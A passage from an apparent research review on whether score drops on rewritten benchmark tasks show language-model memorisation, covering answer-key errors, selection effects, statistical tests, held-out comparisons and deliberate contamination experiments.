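Natural changes can confuse a model too. Hort and colleagues discarded the faulty transformations and applied the remaining 16 to functions that two older models had to classify as vulnerable to attack or safe. The models changed their answer in 49% of cases. Nearly two thirds of the rewritten functions came from four transformations that altered only whitespace, comments or dead code. The functions came from the dataset's test set, so brittleness is a more likely explanation than lost recall. Both models were already weak, with accuracies of 65% and 62% on a task where always answering "safe" would be right about 54% of the time. Current models may therefore be much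 steadier.

To test directly whether a strange-looking variant is fair, researchers could give it to programmers who have never seen the original, and give the original to a similar group. Fascendini and colleagues did something like this with their riddles, and people found the altered versions easier. If programmers solved both versions of a coding task equally often and in about the same time, it would be hard to blame unnatural code for a model's failure. If they also struggled with the variant, its greater difficulty would be enough to explain a fall in the model's score.

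## Who decides the right answer to a changed task?

Anyone who changes a benchmark task must also decide what now counts as a correct answer. Code can often compute the new answer. In one recent study, experts found no errors in 209 new mathematics problems whose answers came from programs. Other audits have found faults in between a few percent and a quarter of generated tasks. Even the lower rates could explain some of the smaller published falls in score without any memorisation.

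### The oracle problem

Software testers face the same difficulty. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines the oracle problem as the challenge of telling a program's correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour on a given input. The paper describes a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, but that nobody can know except in the most trivial cases. Real oracles may be unsound, accepting some wrong outputs, or incomplete, rejecting some right ones.

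Classical mutation testing largely avoids the problem by using the original program as its oracle. In *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, Jia and Harman describe how the tester first runs the tests on the original program and repairs it if any fail. Someone still has to check the original program's outputs, but all testing requires this.

When a mutation tester changes `a + b` to `a - b`, the sum is still the right answer, so the mutant is wrong. But when a benchmark designer changes a word problem from adding to subtracting, the difference becomes the right answer, and somebody has to work it out because the original answer can't serve as a reference.

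Barr and colleagues make a similar distinction between new versions of a program. If programmers have only repaired faults, the old oracle still applies. If the requirements have changed, the old and new oracles must differ on at least one input. In this respect, a meaning-preserving variant is like a repaired program and an answer-changing variant is like a program with new requirements.

### Six sources of answers

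| Source of the answer | Suitable tasks | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The original answer or tests | Reworded questions, renamed code | The change alters the answer by accident, or the original key was wrong |
| A template with an answer program | Calculations with new numbers | The program doesn't match the question, and the error recurs in every variant |
| Running the changed code | Predicting what code does | The output varies between runs, or the task is to say what the code should do |
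| The recorded position of a planted fault | Finding an error in code or a proof | The change is harmless, or the original contains another error |
| Human experts | Almost any task, in small numbers | Experts make mistakes and disagree |
| Another language model | Almost any task, in large numbers | It makes the same mistakes as the models under test |

SchrodingerRepo carries over the original tests. Chen and colleagues also had human reviewers compare 100 random samples at each level of disguise with the originals, and they confirmed that the task was the same. But carrying over tests also preserves existing errors, such as the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traced mistakes from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, into later benchmarks, where some recurred across many generated variants. Inherited errors usually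 distort a comparison less than new ones, because they lower scores on both the originals and the variants.

In *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 turned each problem into a template, which consists of a question with blanks, a generator that fills them in, and a program that computes the answer. For example, if Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob, the template replaces 5 and 2 with n and k, and the program returns n − k. The program has to reproduce the known answer for the original numbers, which is 3 here. That check is weak by itself, since a program that returned k + 1 would also pass.

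Experts therefore solved the new problems without seeing the code. They found no errors in the 209 variants of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and Beyond-AIME, a harder collection. With 95% confidence, the true error rate is below 1.4%.

The results were much worse when GPT-5 made problems harder by changing the calculation itself, which left no known answer to check against. The experts at first accepted only 1,733 of 2,299 problems (75.4%), and repairs raised the share to 95.1%. Some questions had two possible readings, but the program computed only one answer, so running it couldn't reveal the ambiguity.

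A faulty template gives every variant a faulty answer key, so generating more variants doesn't help. Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025), in *EngTrace*, had experts review 150 engineering templates. In the first round, the experts rejected 15 of the 147 that had passed a screening by three language models. To check the experts, the researchers slipped four faulty templates into each set of 30, which is mutation testing with reviewers in place of the test suite. All 15 reviewers caught all four.

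The position of a planted fault is the right answer only if the step there is really invalid. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) asks models to name the first invalid step in a solution to an equation, or to answer −1 if there is none. Some solutions contain unusual steps, such as squaring both sides. Squaring x = 3 gives x² = 9, which −3 also satisfies, so the solution is valid only if it goes on to check both candidates in the original equation. The generated solutions include that check.

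A planted flaw can also be too small to settle which of two answers is better. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* describes pairs in RM-Bench, a benchmark for models that judge answers, where the answer key ranks a very brief answer above a detailed one with a planted flaw. The detailed answer may still be more useful.

Experts can write and check answers to almost anything, but their checks miss some errors. For MATH-Perturb, a second annotator checked every answer, and Huang and colleagues then re-examined every problem where o1-mini's answer differed from the answer key. This finds errors efficiently, but it misses any wrong answer in the key that o1-mini also gave, so the remaining errors would inflate o1-mini's score.

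Experts may also overlook flaws or disagree about them. In *BenchBench* (2026), two reviewers checked 146 model-written questions for fatal flaws and gave the same verdict on 97.3% of the questions. However, at least one reviewer flagged five of the questions, and the agreement rate implies that both flagged only one of those five. In *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), five experts judged which problems to include, and their agreement was 0.164 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

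Language models can produce answer keys much faster. *X-Coder* (2026) describes a human check of 150 generated programming tasks, which found errors in 12.7% of the model-written solutions and in 12.7% of the sets of expected test outputs, which had been chosen by vote. Nearly all the wrong outputs were blank, which is easy to detect. Shared mistakes are harder to catch. If several models give the old answer to an altered version of a famous puzzle, the vote will put that answer in the key.

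### Running the changed code

Li, Su and Lyu (2026), in *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications*, ran code to make the answer keys for RepoReason, a benchmark based on the tests of seven Python projects. These tests contain assertions, such as `assert len(cache) == 5`, which make a test fail if a condition is false. RepoReason hides the 5, and an agent has to work it out by reading the project's code without running it.

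A model may have seen the original tests in training, so the researchers change them first:

1. GPT-5.2 rewrites a test. It renames local variables, restructures the code and changes constants or inputs, but keeps the same calls to the project's functions.
2. In the same rewrite, it replaces each assertion with a statement that prints the value the assertion was checking.
3. The test runs, and the researchers' software captures the printed values.
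4. A language model turns those values back into assertions in the style of the original.
5. The finished test runs again. The software discards it unless it passes and still makes the original function calls.
6. The software hides one of the values. It skips values that might change between runs, such as timestamps, and conditions with many right answers, such as `x > 10`.

One example comes from SymPy, the computer algebra program. In simplified form, the test changes like this:

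```
# original
assert solve(2*sin(x) - cos(x), x) == [atan(1/2)]

# step 2: print the value
print(solve(3*sin(x) - 2*cos(x), x))

# step 4: rebuild the assertion
assert solve(3*sin(x) - 2*cos(x), x) == [atan(2/3)]
```

SymPy solved the new equation, so GPT-5.2 did not have to. The answer is easy to confirm by hand, since 3 sin x = 2 cos x gives tan x = 2/3.

The second run in step 5 checks only that the model copied the values correctly and that the output is stable, because the assertions contain values the same code has just returned. If SymPy had a bug, the answer key would contain the bug's result. That is fine for RepoReason, where the correct answer is whatever the code returns, bugs included. But the method could not supply the key for a repair task, because the faulty code doesn't produce the right output.

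These changes lowered DeepSeek-v3.1-Terminus's score from 73.15% to 60.96%. Li and colleagues report that the model solved the original but not the changed version in 10.71% of cases, which they call its memorisation rate. The two figures can't come from the same set of tasks, because a net fall of 12.19 points means at least 12.19% of tasks went from solved to unsolved.

### How far can wrong keys lower a score?

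Wrong answer keys lower a score in the same way as faulty rewordings. If 5% of the variants have a wrong key, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 85.5% on the full set of variants, a drop of 4.5 points that is not caused by memorisation.

More generally, let a be the model's true accuracy, and let e₁ and e₂ be the shares of wrong keys among the originals and the variants. If wrong answers never happen to match wrong keys, then

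apparent fall = a(e₂ − e₁)

Stronger models therefore lose more points. With the same 5% of keys wrong, a model that is right 40% of the time loses only 2 points. Measured scores can also rise, because new keys are sometimes better than old ones. Questions that two strong models both miss are often faulty, and the share that both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed fell from 2.12% to 0.76% after Cheng and colleagues rewrote GSM8K.

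If the original answer keys are correct, dividing a drop in score by the original score gives the share of changed tasks that would need wrong keys to explain the whole drop. For GPT-4o's 4.0-point drop on rewritten Java bugs, that share is only 6%. The table gives the share for some larger drops.

| Experiment | Original score | Fall in points | Wrong keys needed | Faults found by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
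| SchrodingerRepo, DeepSeek-v4-Flash (Chen and colleagues) | 72.8% | 6.0 | 8% | None in 100 samples per level |
| GSM8K with new numbers, most models (Xu and colleagues) | About 95% | About 10 | 11% | 3.3% of a sample |
| AIME 2024 with new values, average of 16 models (Cheng and colleagues) | 84.5% | 14.2 | 17% | None in 60 |
| Competition problems where the old method fails, o1-mini (Huang and colleagues) | 94.3% | 15.8 | 17% | None left after checks of all 279 |

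Wrong answer keys probably don't explain most of these falls. The exception is GSM8K, where an error rate of 3.3% would account for about 3 of the 10 points. That rate also comes from a small sample. Xu and colleagues report 50 questions for each kind of change, though a rate of 3.33% better fits 2 faults in 60. Even with 60 questions, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 11%, which would explain the whole fall.

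### Circularity

GPT-5 wrote VeRA's new problems, judged whether their answers were right, and was one of the 16 models tested on them. To see whether it mattered which model wrote the problems, Cheng and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 write variants of the AIME problems instead. Scores on AIME 2024 still fell, by 12.8 and 15.1 points.

A model that helps make a benchmark does not necessarily have an advantage on it. GPT-5.2 wrote RepoReason's variants, labelled their difficulty and took the test. Among five models, it had the second-highest score on the tasks it had labelled easy (76%) and the lowest on those it had labelled hard (31%). It may have labelled tasks hard because it found them hard itself.

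Filters can also be circular when they depend on the results of the models being tested. Haroon and colleagues kept a planted fault only if at least one of their ten models could find it. Suppose a benchmark has 100 variants, of which 10 have wrong answer keys and 20 are sound but too hard for every model. This kind of filter would normally remove all 30. A model that solves 56 of the 90 sound variants (62%) would then score 56 out of 70 (80%). The filter removes wrong keys, but it also inflates the score by removing the hardest sound variants. A wrong key can still survive if one of the models makes the same mistake.

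VeRA's filter for harder problems has a similar weakness. GPT-5 judges the program's answer twice and altered answers three times, and VeRA keeps the problem if at least four of the five judgements are correct. The filter removed 44% of the new problems based on Beyond-AIME whose programs had run successfully. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the hardest problems are the most likely to fail the check. This may be one reason why the average score on AMO-Bench, a set of olympiad problems, rose from 31.8% to 44.6% when they tried to make the problems harder.

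Keeping only the tasks that models fail causes the opposite problem, because it raises the share of tasks with wrong answer keys. Suppose 20 of 1,000 variants have wrong keys and a model solves 95% of the other 980. It will be marked wrong on 49 sound variants and all 20 with wrong keys, so wrong keys account for 29% of the failures. VeRA's results show a milder effect. Experts initially accepted 72% of the harder problems based on AIME 2024, Beyond-AIME and AMO-Bench, but only 65% of those that GPT-5 had selected as the hardest.

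When the same system changes a task and checks the result, people outside the process can provide an independent check by reviewing a random sample. In *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026), the system that adds distracting material to agents' tasks also runs the automatic checks, so three people review a sample of the accepted variants. A variant passes only if all three judge that the task is intact, and a reviewer who is unsure must fail it.

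### Essays and open-ended research

No program can compute the right answer to an essay question. Cheng and colleagues note that proofs and commonsense questions also need another source of answers. Benchmarks that rely on computed answers therefore tend to use tasks with answers a program can calculate. EngTrace's problems, for instance, resemble exam questions because a program must be able to calculate every step.

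Meaning-preserving variants are still possible without an answer key. The reviewers in *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* also assessed tasks that had no standard answer, checking that the goal was unchanged, the necessary evidence was still there, and the added material neither gave hints nor contradicted the rest. An experimenter could then have the same graders mark responses to both versions without telling them which was which. Using the same graders matters because, in an early check for *WirelessMathBench-XL*, changing the judge moved models' scores by 3.4 to 9.3 points, as much as many of the falls attributed to memorisation.

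When a variant changes the correct answer, the experimenter can grade just the part of the response that should change. If the original question asks for an essay in favour of a policy and the variant asks for one against it, any reader can tell which side the essay takes. In a research task, the experimenter could supply simulated data without a well-known effect and see whether the model reports the effect anyway. Such checks could catch a model that repeats a familiar argument or finding, but a badly argued essay on the correct side would pass.

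## Does a fall in score show memorisation?

A lower score on changed tasks doesn't by itself show that a model had memorised the originals. The fall may be due to chance, the changed tasks may be harder, or the model may be sensitive to wording even on tasks it has never seen. The best check is to make the same changes to held-out tasks and see whether the score falls there too. The few experiments like this have used small or imperfect comparison sets.

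The argument from a fall in score to memorisation needs five premises:

1. The model really does worse on the variants, and would not have done just as badly on a second attempt at the originals.
2. The variants are clear and their answer key is right.
3. The variants are no harder than the originals for a competent solver who has seen neither.
4. The same changes would not cost the model as much on unfamiliar tasks.
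5. The model lost access to its knowledge of those particular tasks, and not to general knowledge of the subject or project.

### Did the score really fall?

It can be hard to establish even that a score has fallen, as the dispute over *GSM-Symbolic* shows. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models on 100 grade-school problems and on 50 sets of variants with new names and numbers. They used a t-test to compare each model's 50 variant scores with its original score, and found significant differences for the great majority of models.

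That test treats the original score as exact, although it comes from only 100 questions. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, solved 88 of them. A model with a true success rate from about 80% to 93% could plausibly get that result, and Phi-3.5-mini's average on the variants, 82.1%, is within this range.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, used a test that allows for chance in both scores. Three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, one did significantly better, and the other 21 did not differ significantly. Most of the scores had fallen, so they also tested the models as a group. Related models tend to make similar mistakes, so they chose seven that were reasonably independent. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had really changed, was 0.047 when they used the largest model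 in each family and 0.078 when they used the smallest. The usual threshold is 0.05, and they call this weak evidence of a general decline.

Two of the four significant results for single models are doubtful: one of the three falls and the only rise. In the published scores, Gemma-7b has the same average and spread on the variants as its instruction-tuned version, although the two scored 50% and 33% on the originals. Llama3-8b also matches its instruction-tuned version exactly. These matches look like copying errors.

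In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. The critics' statistical test treats each answer like the toss of a biased coin. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that someone who understands a question should get it right every time, whatever names appear in it. They give the example of a pupil who can answer all ten easy questions in an exam and none of the ten hard ones. The pupil scores 50%, but not by luck. Gemma2-9b did not behave like this pupil, because it sometimes solved a problem and then failed the same problem with only the names changed.

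Problems do differ in difficulty. Since each variant comes from one of the original problems, a good test should compare each problem with its own variants, which makes a real fall easier to detect. But a model that makes occasional slips will fail some variants of problems it has solved, even if it never saw any of them in training, so inconsistency is not evidence of memorisation.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, made the matched comparison. They reran 20 of the open models and allowed each problem its own difficulty in the analysis. Eight of the 20 showed a significant change, when chance alone would produce about one. Gemma-7b was not among the eight, which fits the suspicion of a copying error. The decline therefore seems real for some of these models, but much less general than the original study suggested.

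### Retesting only solved tasks

A score can also appear to fall because of how researchers choose the tasks. Suppose a model fixes a certain bug 10% of the time. Researchers let it try ten times and keep the bug only if it succeeds at least once, which happens 65% of the time. They never count the cases where the model was unlucky and failed all ten attempts, so the average success rate they measure is too high. If p is the true rate, then

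average measured rate = p / (1 − (1 − p)¹⁰)

For p = 10%, this is about 15%. If the researchers then run the same bug again without changing anything, they should expect a success rate of 10%. The score appears to fall by about five points, although neither the model nor the task has changed. The effect is largest for tasks that the model rarely solves:

| True success rate | Chance that researchers keep the task | Average measured rate if kept | Expected fall on an unchanged rerun |
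|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 12.5% | 7.5 points |
| 10% | 65% | 15.4% | 5.4 points |
| 30% | 97% | 30.9% | 0.9 points |
| 50% | 99.9% | 50.0% | Less than 0.1 points |

De Koning and colleagues used this rule when they rewrote Java bugs. They compared the same ten runs that had qualified each bug with ten runs on its rewritten version. The rule matters most for StarCoder2, the weakest model, which averaged 13.9% on its 36 bugs. If all 36 had the same true success rate, that rate would be about 7.6%, and the score would fall by 6.3 points on a rerun of the unchanged bugs. The observed fall was 7.8 points, so selection could explain most of it.

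Selection matters much less for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which fixed most of the bugs it was given in most attempts. Its score still fell by 4.1 points in de Koning's thesis, which tested the three strongest models on the same set of bugs.

A similar problem affects the finding that scores fell most on bugs that the model had fixed in at least 70% of the original runs. Some bugs were in that group by luck, and the score on a bug fixed in every run cannot rise. The group's score would therefore tend to fall even if the same bugs were rerun unchanged.

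Selection has a stronger effect when the model attempts each original problem only once. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Limited Reasoning Ability on Coding Problems*, Jo, Engelmann and Choi (2025) gave GPT-4o 1,191 LeetCode problems and kept the 750 it solved. When they replaced the most important word in each of these with a synonym, GPT-4o solved 93%. The original score was 100% only because they had removed every failure, but they interpret the fall to 93% as a sign of memorisation.

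Rerunning the same problems unchanged could have given the same result. Suppose GPT-4o always solves 650 of the problems, solves another 200 half the time, and never solves the rest. On the first run it would solve about 650 + 100 = 750. The researchers kept only the problems it solved, so on a second run it would solve all 650 again but only about 50 of the other 100, for a total of about 700 out of 750, or 93%.

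The effect of adding more synonyms also suggests that the wording mattered little. GPT-4o failed 56 problems after one replacement, 68 after two and 70 after three. Most of the failures appeared with the first replacement, as we would expect if GPT-4o solved many of those problems only some of the time. If each new word made the original harder to recognise, failures should have kept rising. Jo and colleagues also found that GPT-4o did worse on more recent problems of medium and high difficulty, a result that selection doesn't affect. GPT-4o may have memorised the older problems, or the newer ones may be harder than older ones with the same difficulty label.

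Haroon and colleagues also retested only the planted faults that a model had already located. Llama 3.1 8B had located 9% to 16% of the Python faults. On a second attempt at the same prompts, it would miss at least 84% of the faults it had already located if it had the same chance of locating every fault, and none if it always gave the same answer to the same prompt. The true figure must lie between these extremes, and finding it would require an unchanged rerun.

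None of these three studies reports such a rerun. Researchers can avoid the problem by using one batch of runs to choose the tasks, then collecting fresh runs on both the originals and the variants. They can also retest every task, as Mirzadeh and colleagues did. Chen and colleagues did the same for three of their four models. For the fourth, they chose issues by signs of leakage rather than by whether the model had solved them.

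### Harder and less clear variants

Even a real fall in score may only mean that the variants are harder. The variants in *GSM-Symbolic* contain larger numbers than the originals, which makes arithmetic errors more likely. Ivanova and colleagues give the example of a problem about 62 toys, where the answer is 14 bouncy balls. The template for its variants draws the total from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200, so it cannot produce the original problem.

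To estimate the effect, they measured how often two models made mistakes when adding numbers of different lengths. For this template, they predicted that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time, compared with 86.6% if the numbers had stayed close to the originals. That is a difference of 4.5 points, and the model's score on the whole benchmark fell by 5.9 points. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, though, the predicted difference was only 0.8 points. One template also can't show how much harder the other 99 are.

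Mirzadeh and colleagues had concluded that arithmetic mattered little, after finding that 98.9% of the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's solutions were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. That small difference builds up over several steps. In a solution with four equations, the chance of getting them all right would drop from 95.7% to 93.4%. Arithmetic would then explain about 2 of the 8 points that this model lost.

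Długosz and colleagues analysed more models. They confirmed that the variants contain larger numbers. When they added number size to their statistical model, four of the eight significant changes were no longer significant. This weakens the case for memorisation, but it doesn't prove that arithmetic caused the whole change in those four models, because an effect can lose significance without disappearing.

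Unclear variants can lower scores too. In *GSM-Symbolic*, adding an irrelevant statement lowered GPT-4o's score from 94.9% to 63.1%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a repeat of this test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original variants were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, and scores fell by about as much as before. But many of the added statements were arguably relevant. In one basketball problem, the added statement was that officials had reviewed three of a player's baskets and confirmed them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. A careful reader might well take that into account.

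GPT-5.5 then checked the statements and judged only 117 of 945 to be truly irrelevant. On those 117, the models' scores fell by no more than two points, and none of the falls was distinguishable from zero.

The filter may have removed difficult variants as well as unfair ones, because a model that is likely to use a statement may also be likely to label it ambiguous. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, labelled 36% of the statements irrelevant, three times as many as the first, though the falls in score were still indistinguishable from zero. Ambiguity also can't explain every error in the original study. One problem required the current cost of some school supplies, and gave today's prices along with the fact that prices had been 10% lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview calculated the total at last year's prices.

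### Sensitivity to wording

Brittleness can also lower scores. One way to measure it is to leave the tasks alone and change only the text around them.

Pan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Evaluating Code LLM Benchmarks Under Semantic Mutation*, did this for eight coding tasks from three benchmarks. A benchmark normally puts each problem into a fixed template of instructions, headings and separators. The researchers had GPT-4o make small changes to these templates, such as replacing the heading `[ANSWER]` with `## Response ##`. GPT-4o also corrected any inconsistencies this caused, such as an instruction that still mentioned the old heading. The researchers checked the results by hand, then tested ten open models on the final 100 templates for each task.

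On a CRUXEval task, the score of CodeLlama-7B-Instruct ranged from 5.4% below its original value to 11% above it, depending on the template. Lost recall is a poor explanation for this range, because the code in each problem was unchanged and a model that had memorised the problem should still have recognised it. The increases are even harder to explain that way, since disrupting recall shouldn't improve a score. But an experimenter who had tried only the worst template could have mistaken the fall for a sign of memorisation.

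More capable models were not consistently less sensitive to the template. The templates also changed how models ranked, especially within the same family. The best templates for one model were often not the best for another, so switching to a single better template wouldn't solve the problem. A fairer comparison would use many templates for both the originals and the variants and average the results.

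The prompt also affected results on *GSM-Symbolic*. Długosz and colleagues retested the eight models whose scores differed significantly between the original questions and the variants. They used four other prompt formats, including two that asked for a short Python program instead of a worked solution. For five of the models, the difference was not significant in any of the new formats. For two of these five, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, they could find no explanation except learned patterns, but they acknowledge that the models might just be extremely sensitive to format.

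Changing words within a task can also lower scores because models handle common wording better than rare wording. In *Lexical Popularity*, Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026) studied four small models whose training data are public, so they could count how often each phrase appears there. They replaced nouns and verbs with synonyms, which tended to be rarer in the training data than the original words. The models lost between 16.25% and 27.5% of their accuracy on three tests of everyday knowledge and reading, and less on tests of grammar.

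Even without synonym replacements, the models usually did better on questions made up of common phrases. On PIQA, a test of practical knowledge about physical objects, scores on questions with common and rare phrases differed by as much as 20%. Some phrases may be common because the test questions themselves appear in the training data, so this result doesn't rule out contamination. A language model judged that about 95% of a sample of altered sentences kept their meaning, so some of the synonyms may also have made questions unfair.

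These models clearly depend on the wording of their training data, which some people would call a kind of memorisation. But this dependence doesn't inflate a benchmark score, because a model that is weaker with rare words would also lose accuracy if someone put rare words into a question the model had never seen. The benchmark is a misleading guide to how a model will do on new tasks only if the model has an advantage on the tasks it has seen.

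The experiment by Haroon and colleagues shows that scores can fall sharply even when a model has not memorised the answers. The researchers planted the faults themselves, so the training data could not have included their locations, yet harmless edits made the models miss 78% of the faults they had previously located. Selection probably accounts for part of that figure, but not all, because accuracy kept falling with more edits, and selection would have affected every level of editing equally.

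Memory of the original programs could have contributed to the fall, but the misleading comments and dead code could also have distracted a model that had never seen those programs. A fall of this size is therefore not enough to show that a model has lost access to a memorised answer.

### Subtracting the fall on held-out tasks

Researchers can deal with several of these problems at once by making the same changes to tasks that the model can't have seen. Let O be the score on the original tasks and V the score on the variants. The estimated effect of memorisation is

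(O − V on exposed tasks) − (O − V on held-out tasks)

Exposed tasks are those that the model may have seen in training. If the changes make a task harder, or confuse a brittle model, they should also lower the score on held-out tasks. Subtracting the fall on held-out tasks from the fall on exposed tasks removes the part due to these causes. It also removes the selection effect if the researchers choose both sets of tasks in the same way and the model's success rates on the two sets are similar.

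Chen and colleagues ran this comparison with SchrodingerRepo. For GPT-5.4-mini, on 500 exposed issues and 110 held-out ones, the estimate is

(46.8 − 35.6) − (17.27 − 17.27) = 11.2 − 0 = 11.2 points

They conclude that the disguise doesn't make the tasks harder to solve, but the held-out check is too small to support this. The model solved only 19 of the 110 tasks. Losing 24% of its successes, as it did on the exposed issues, would have lowered its score by only about 4 points, and chance could easily hide a fall that small.

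A confidence interval makes the uncertainty clearer. If the two held-out scores came from independent runs, the standard error of the difference between them would be

√(2 × 0.1727 × 0.8273 / 110) = 0.051

or 5.1 points. The 95% interval therefore extends from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 10 points. It is probably too wide, because both runs used the same tasks. If the agent had lost four of its solved tasks and gained four others, for example, a paired calculation would give an interval of 5 points either way. Even this would include a fall of 4 points.

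The exposed scores are uncertain too. If all the scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the estimate of 11.2 points runs from about −0.5 to 23. A paired analysis might well exclude zero, but that requires the results for each task. Without pairing, researchers would need about 650 held-out tasks to reduce the margin of error on the held-out change to 4 points.

The formula also assumes that added difficulty lowers scores by the same number of points at every level of ability, a problem that more data would not fix. If the disguise made every model lose 24% of its successes, whether or not it had seen the tasks, GPT-5.4-mini would lose 11.2 points on the exposed issues and 4.1 on the held-out ones. The formula would attribute the 7.1-point difference to memorisation, even though there was none. Comparing proportional losses avoids this error, and researchers should ideally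 choose held-out tasks that the model solves about as often as the exposed ones.

The amount of work the agent did is better evidence than the held-out score. The disguise increased GPT-5.4-mini's actions by 76% and the text it had to read by 255% on the exposed issues, but by only 8% and 22% on the held-out tasks. Familiarity with the original code evidently saved the agent a lot of effort, although that familiarity may have been general knowledge of the projects.

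The formula also works with less perfect comparison sets. The table applies it to De Koning and colleagues' older and newer Java bugs, and to MATH training and test problems whose numbers Huang and colleagues changed. A negative fall means the score rose.

| Tasks and model | Fall on exposed tasks | Fall on comparison tasks | Estimated effect of memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini | 11.2 | 0.0 | 11.2 |
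| Java bugs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.9 | −0.3 | 5.2 |
| Java bugs, GPT-4o | 4.0 | −1.8 | 5.8 |
| Java bugs, GPT-4o-mini | 5.8 | 8.7 | −2.9 |
| MATH, MetaMath 13B | 25.0 | −2.6 | 27.6 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7 | −1.8 | 11.5 |
| MATH, GPT-4o | 7.9 | 0.8 | 7.1 |
| MATH, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.5 | 7.0 | −1.5 |

Six of the eight estimates are positive, as expected if models had memorised solutions, but most are too uncertain to be informative on their own. The Java comparison uses only 15 to 37 newer bugs for each model. The comparison tasks may also be contaminated, in which case the formula subtracts some of the memorisation it is meant to measure. That could explain the negative estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

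MetaMath's result is by far the strongest evidence of memorisation. Its successes on the test problems rose from 6 to 9. If they had fallen by the same proportion as on the training problems, only 1 or 2 would have remained. Neither harder arithmetic nor general brittleness can easily explain why the same kind of change caused such a large fall only on the problems intended for training.

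## Does a stable score show understanding?

A model that doesn't understand the tasks can still keep its score when they change. Researchers have deliberately trained models on benchmark questions and answers, and the models often kept much of their advantage on reworded versions. A stable score means more when the change alters the correct answer, because the memorised answer is then wrong. Even then, the model may have learned a narrow procedure that covers all the variants, or it may reach right answers through faulty reasoning.

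### Contaminating models on purpose

Sun and colleagues contaminated models themselves so that they would know exactly which benchmark data each one had been trained on. They first ran three tests on 14 open models for signs of earlier training on the benchmarks. One test hid a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asked the model to supply it, which is hard for a model that wasn't trained on the question. Ten models showed no signs of earlier training in any of the tests.

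Sun and colleagues used five benchmarks. Three were MMLU, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. The others were ARC-Challenge, which has school science questions, and RepliQA, which asks about invented people and events. They trained two contaminated copies of each model on each benchmark:

- Mild contamination mixed the benchmark with 20,000 general exercises, to imitate a careless developer.
- Intensive contamination used the benchmark alone, to imitate a developer who wants to cheat.

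Both copies were trained on every question three times. Intensive training on RepliQA raised Yi-1.5-34B's score by 92.9 percentage points but Falcon3-10B's by only 1.9.

The researchers then tried 20 ways of updating a benchmark, using GPT-4o to rewrite the questions. Sixteen kept the meaning, for example by adding typos, swapping in synonyms, translating the question, reordering the answer options, or combining several of these changes. The other four produced a new question on a related subject. For instance, a question about the Sun's effect on the oceans became one about the Moon and the tides.

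### Fidelity and resistance

A good update should leave an uncontaminated model's results alone and take away a contaminated model's advantage. Sun and colleagues check this question by question, because two equal scores can conceal different results. Let R(M, D) be the list of a clean model's results on the original benchmark D, with 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. Let D′ be the updated benchmark and M′ the contaminated copy of the model. H is the share of questions on which two lists differ. Then

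fidelity = 1 − H(R(M, D), R(M, D′))

resistance = 1 − H(R(M, D′), R(M′, D′))

Fidelity is 1 if the clean model gets exactly the same questions right before and after the update. Resistance is 1 if contamination with the original questions changes none of the results on the updated ones. Here is an invented example with five questions:

| Model and benchmark | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
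| Clean, original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 5 |
| Clean, updated | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 of 5 |
| Contaminated, original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 of 5 |
| Contaminated, updated | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 of 5 |

The clean model scores 3 on both versions, but its results on Q3 and Q4 changed, so fidelity is 3/5, or 0.6. On the updated version, the two models differ only on Q5, so resistance is 4/5, or 0.8. Without the update, fidelity would be higher, at 1, but resistance would be lower, at 0.6, because the models differ on Q4 and Q5 of the original.

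It is easy to do well on either fidelity or resistance alone. Leaving the benchmark unchanged gives perfect fidelity, and replacing mathematics questions with history questions would probably give high resistance.

### Twenty updates, none of them good enough

None of the 16 meaning-preserving updates had significantly higher resistance than the unchanged version on every benchmark, and none combined high resistance with high fidelity. The table gives average results for the ten models, with resistance measured after intensive contamination.

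| Update | MMLU fidelity | MMLU resistance | RepliQA fidelity | RepliQA resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.852 | 1.000 | 0.597 |
| Typing errors | 0.927 | 0.854 | 0.969 | 0.666 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.859 | 0.964 | 0.688 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.855 | 0.962 | 0.959 |
| MPA (several rewrites combined) | 0.686 | 0.889 | 0.957 | 0.803 |
| New question on related facts | 0.655 | 0.965 | Not tested | Not tested |

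RepliQA gives the clearest evidence that recall can survive rewording. Its facts are invented, so clean models can answer hardly any of its questions, and nearly every difference between a clean and a contaminated model must come from a memorised answer. The two models differed on about 40% of the original questions and still differed on 31% after the researchers swapped in synonyms. Synonyms removed only about a quarter of the contaminated model's advantage, whereas translation into Chinese removed about nine tenths.

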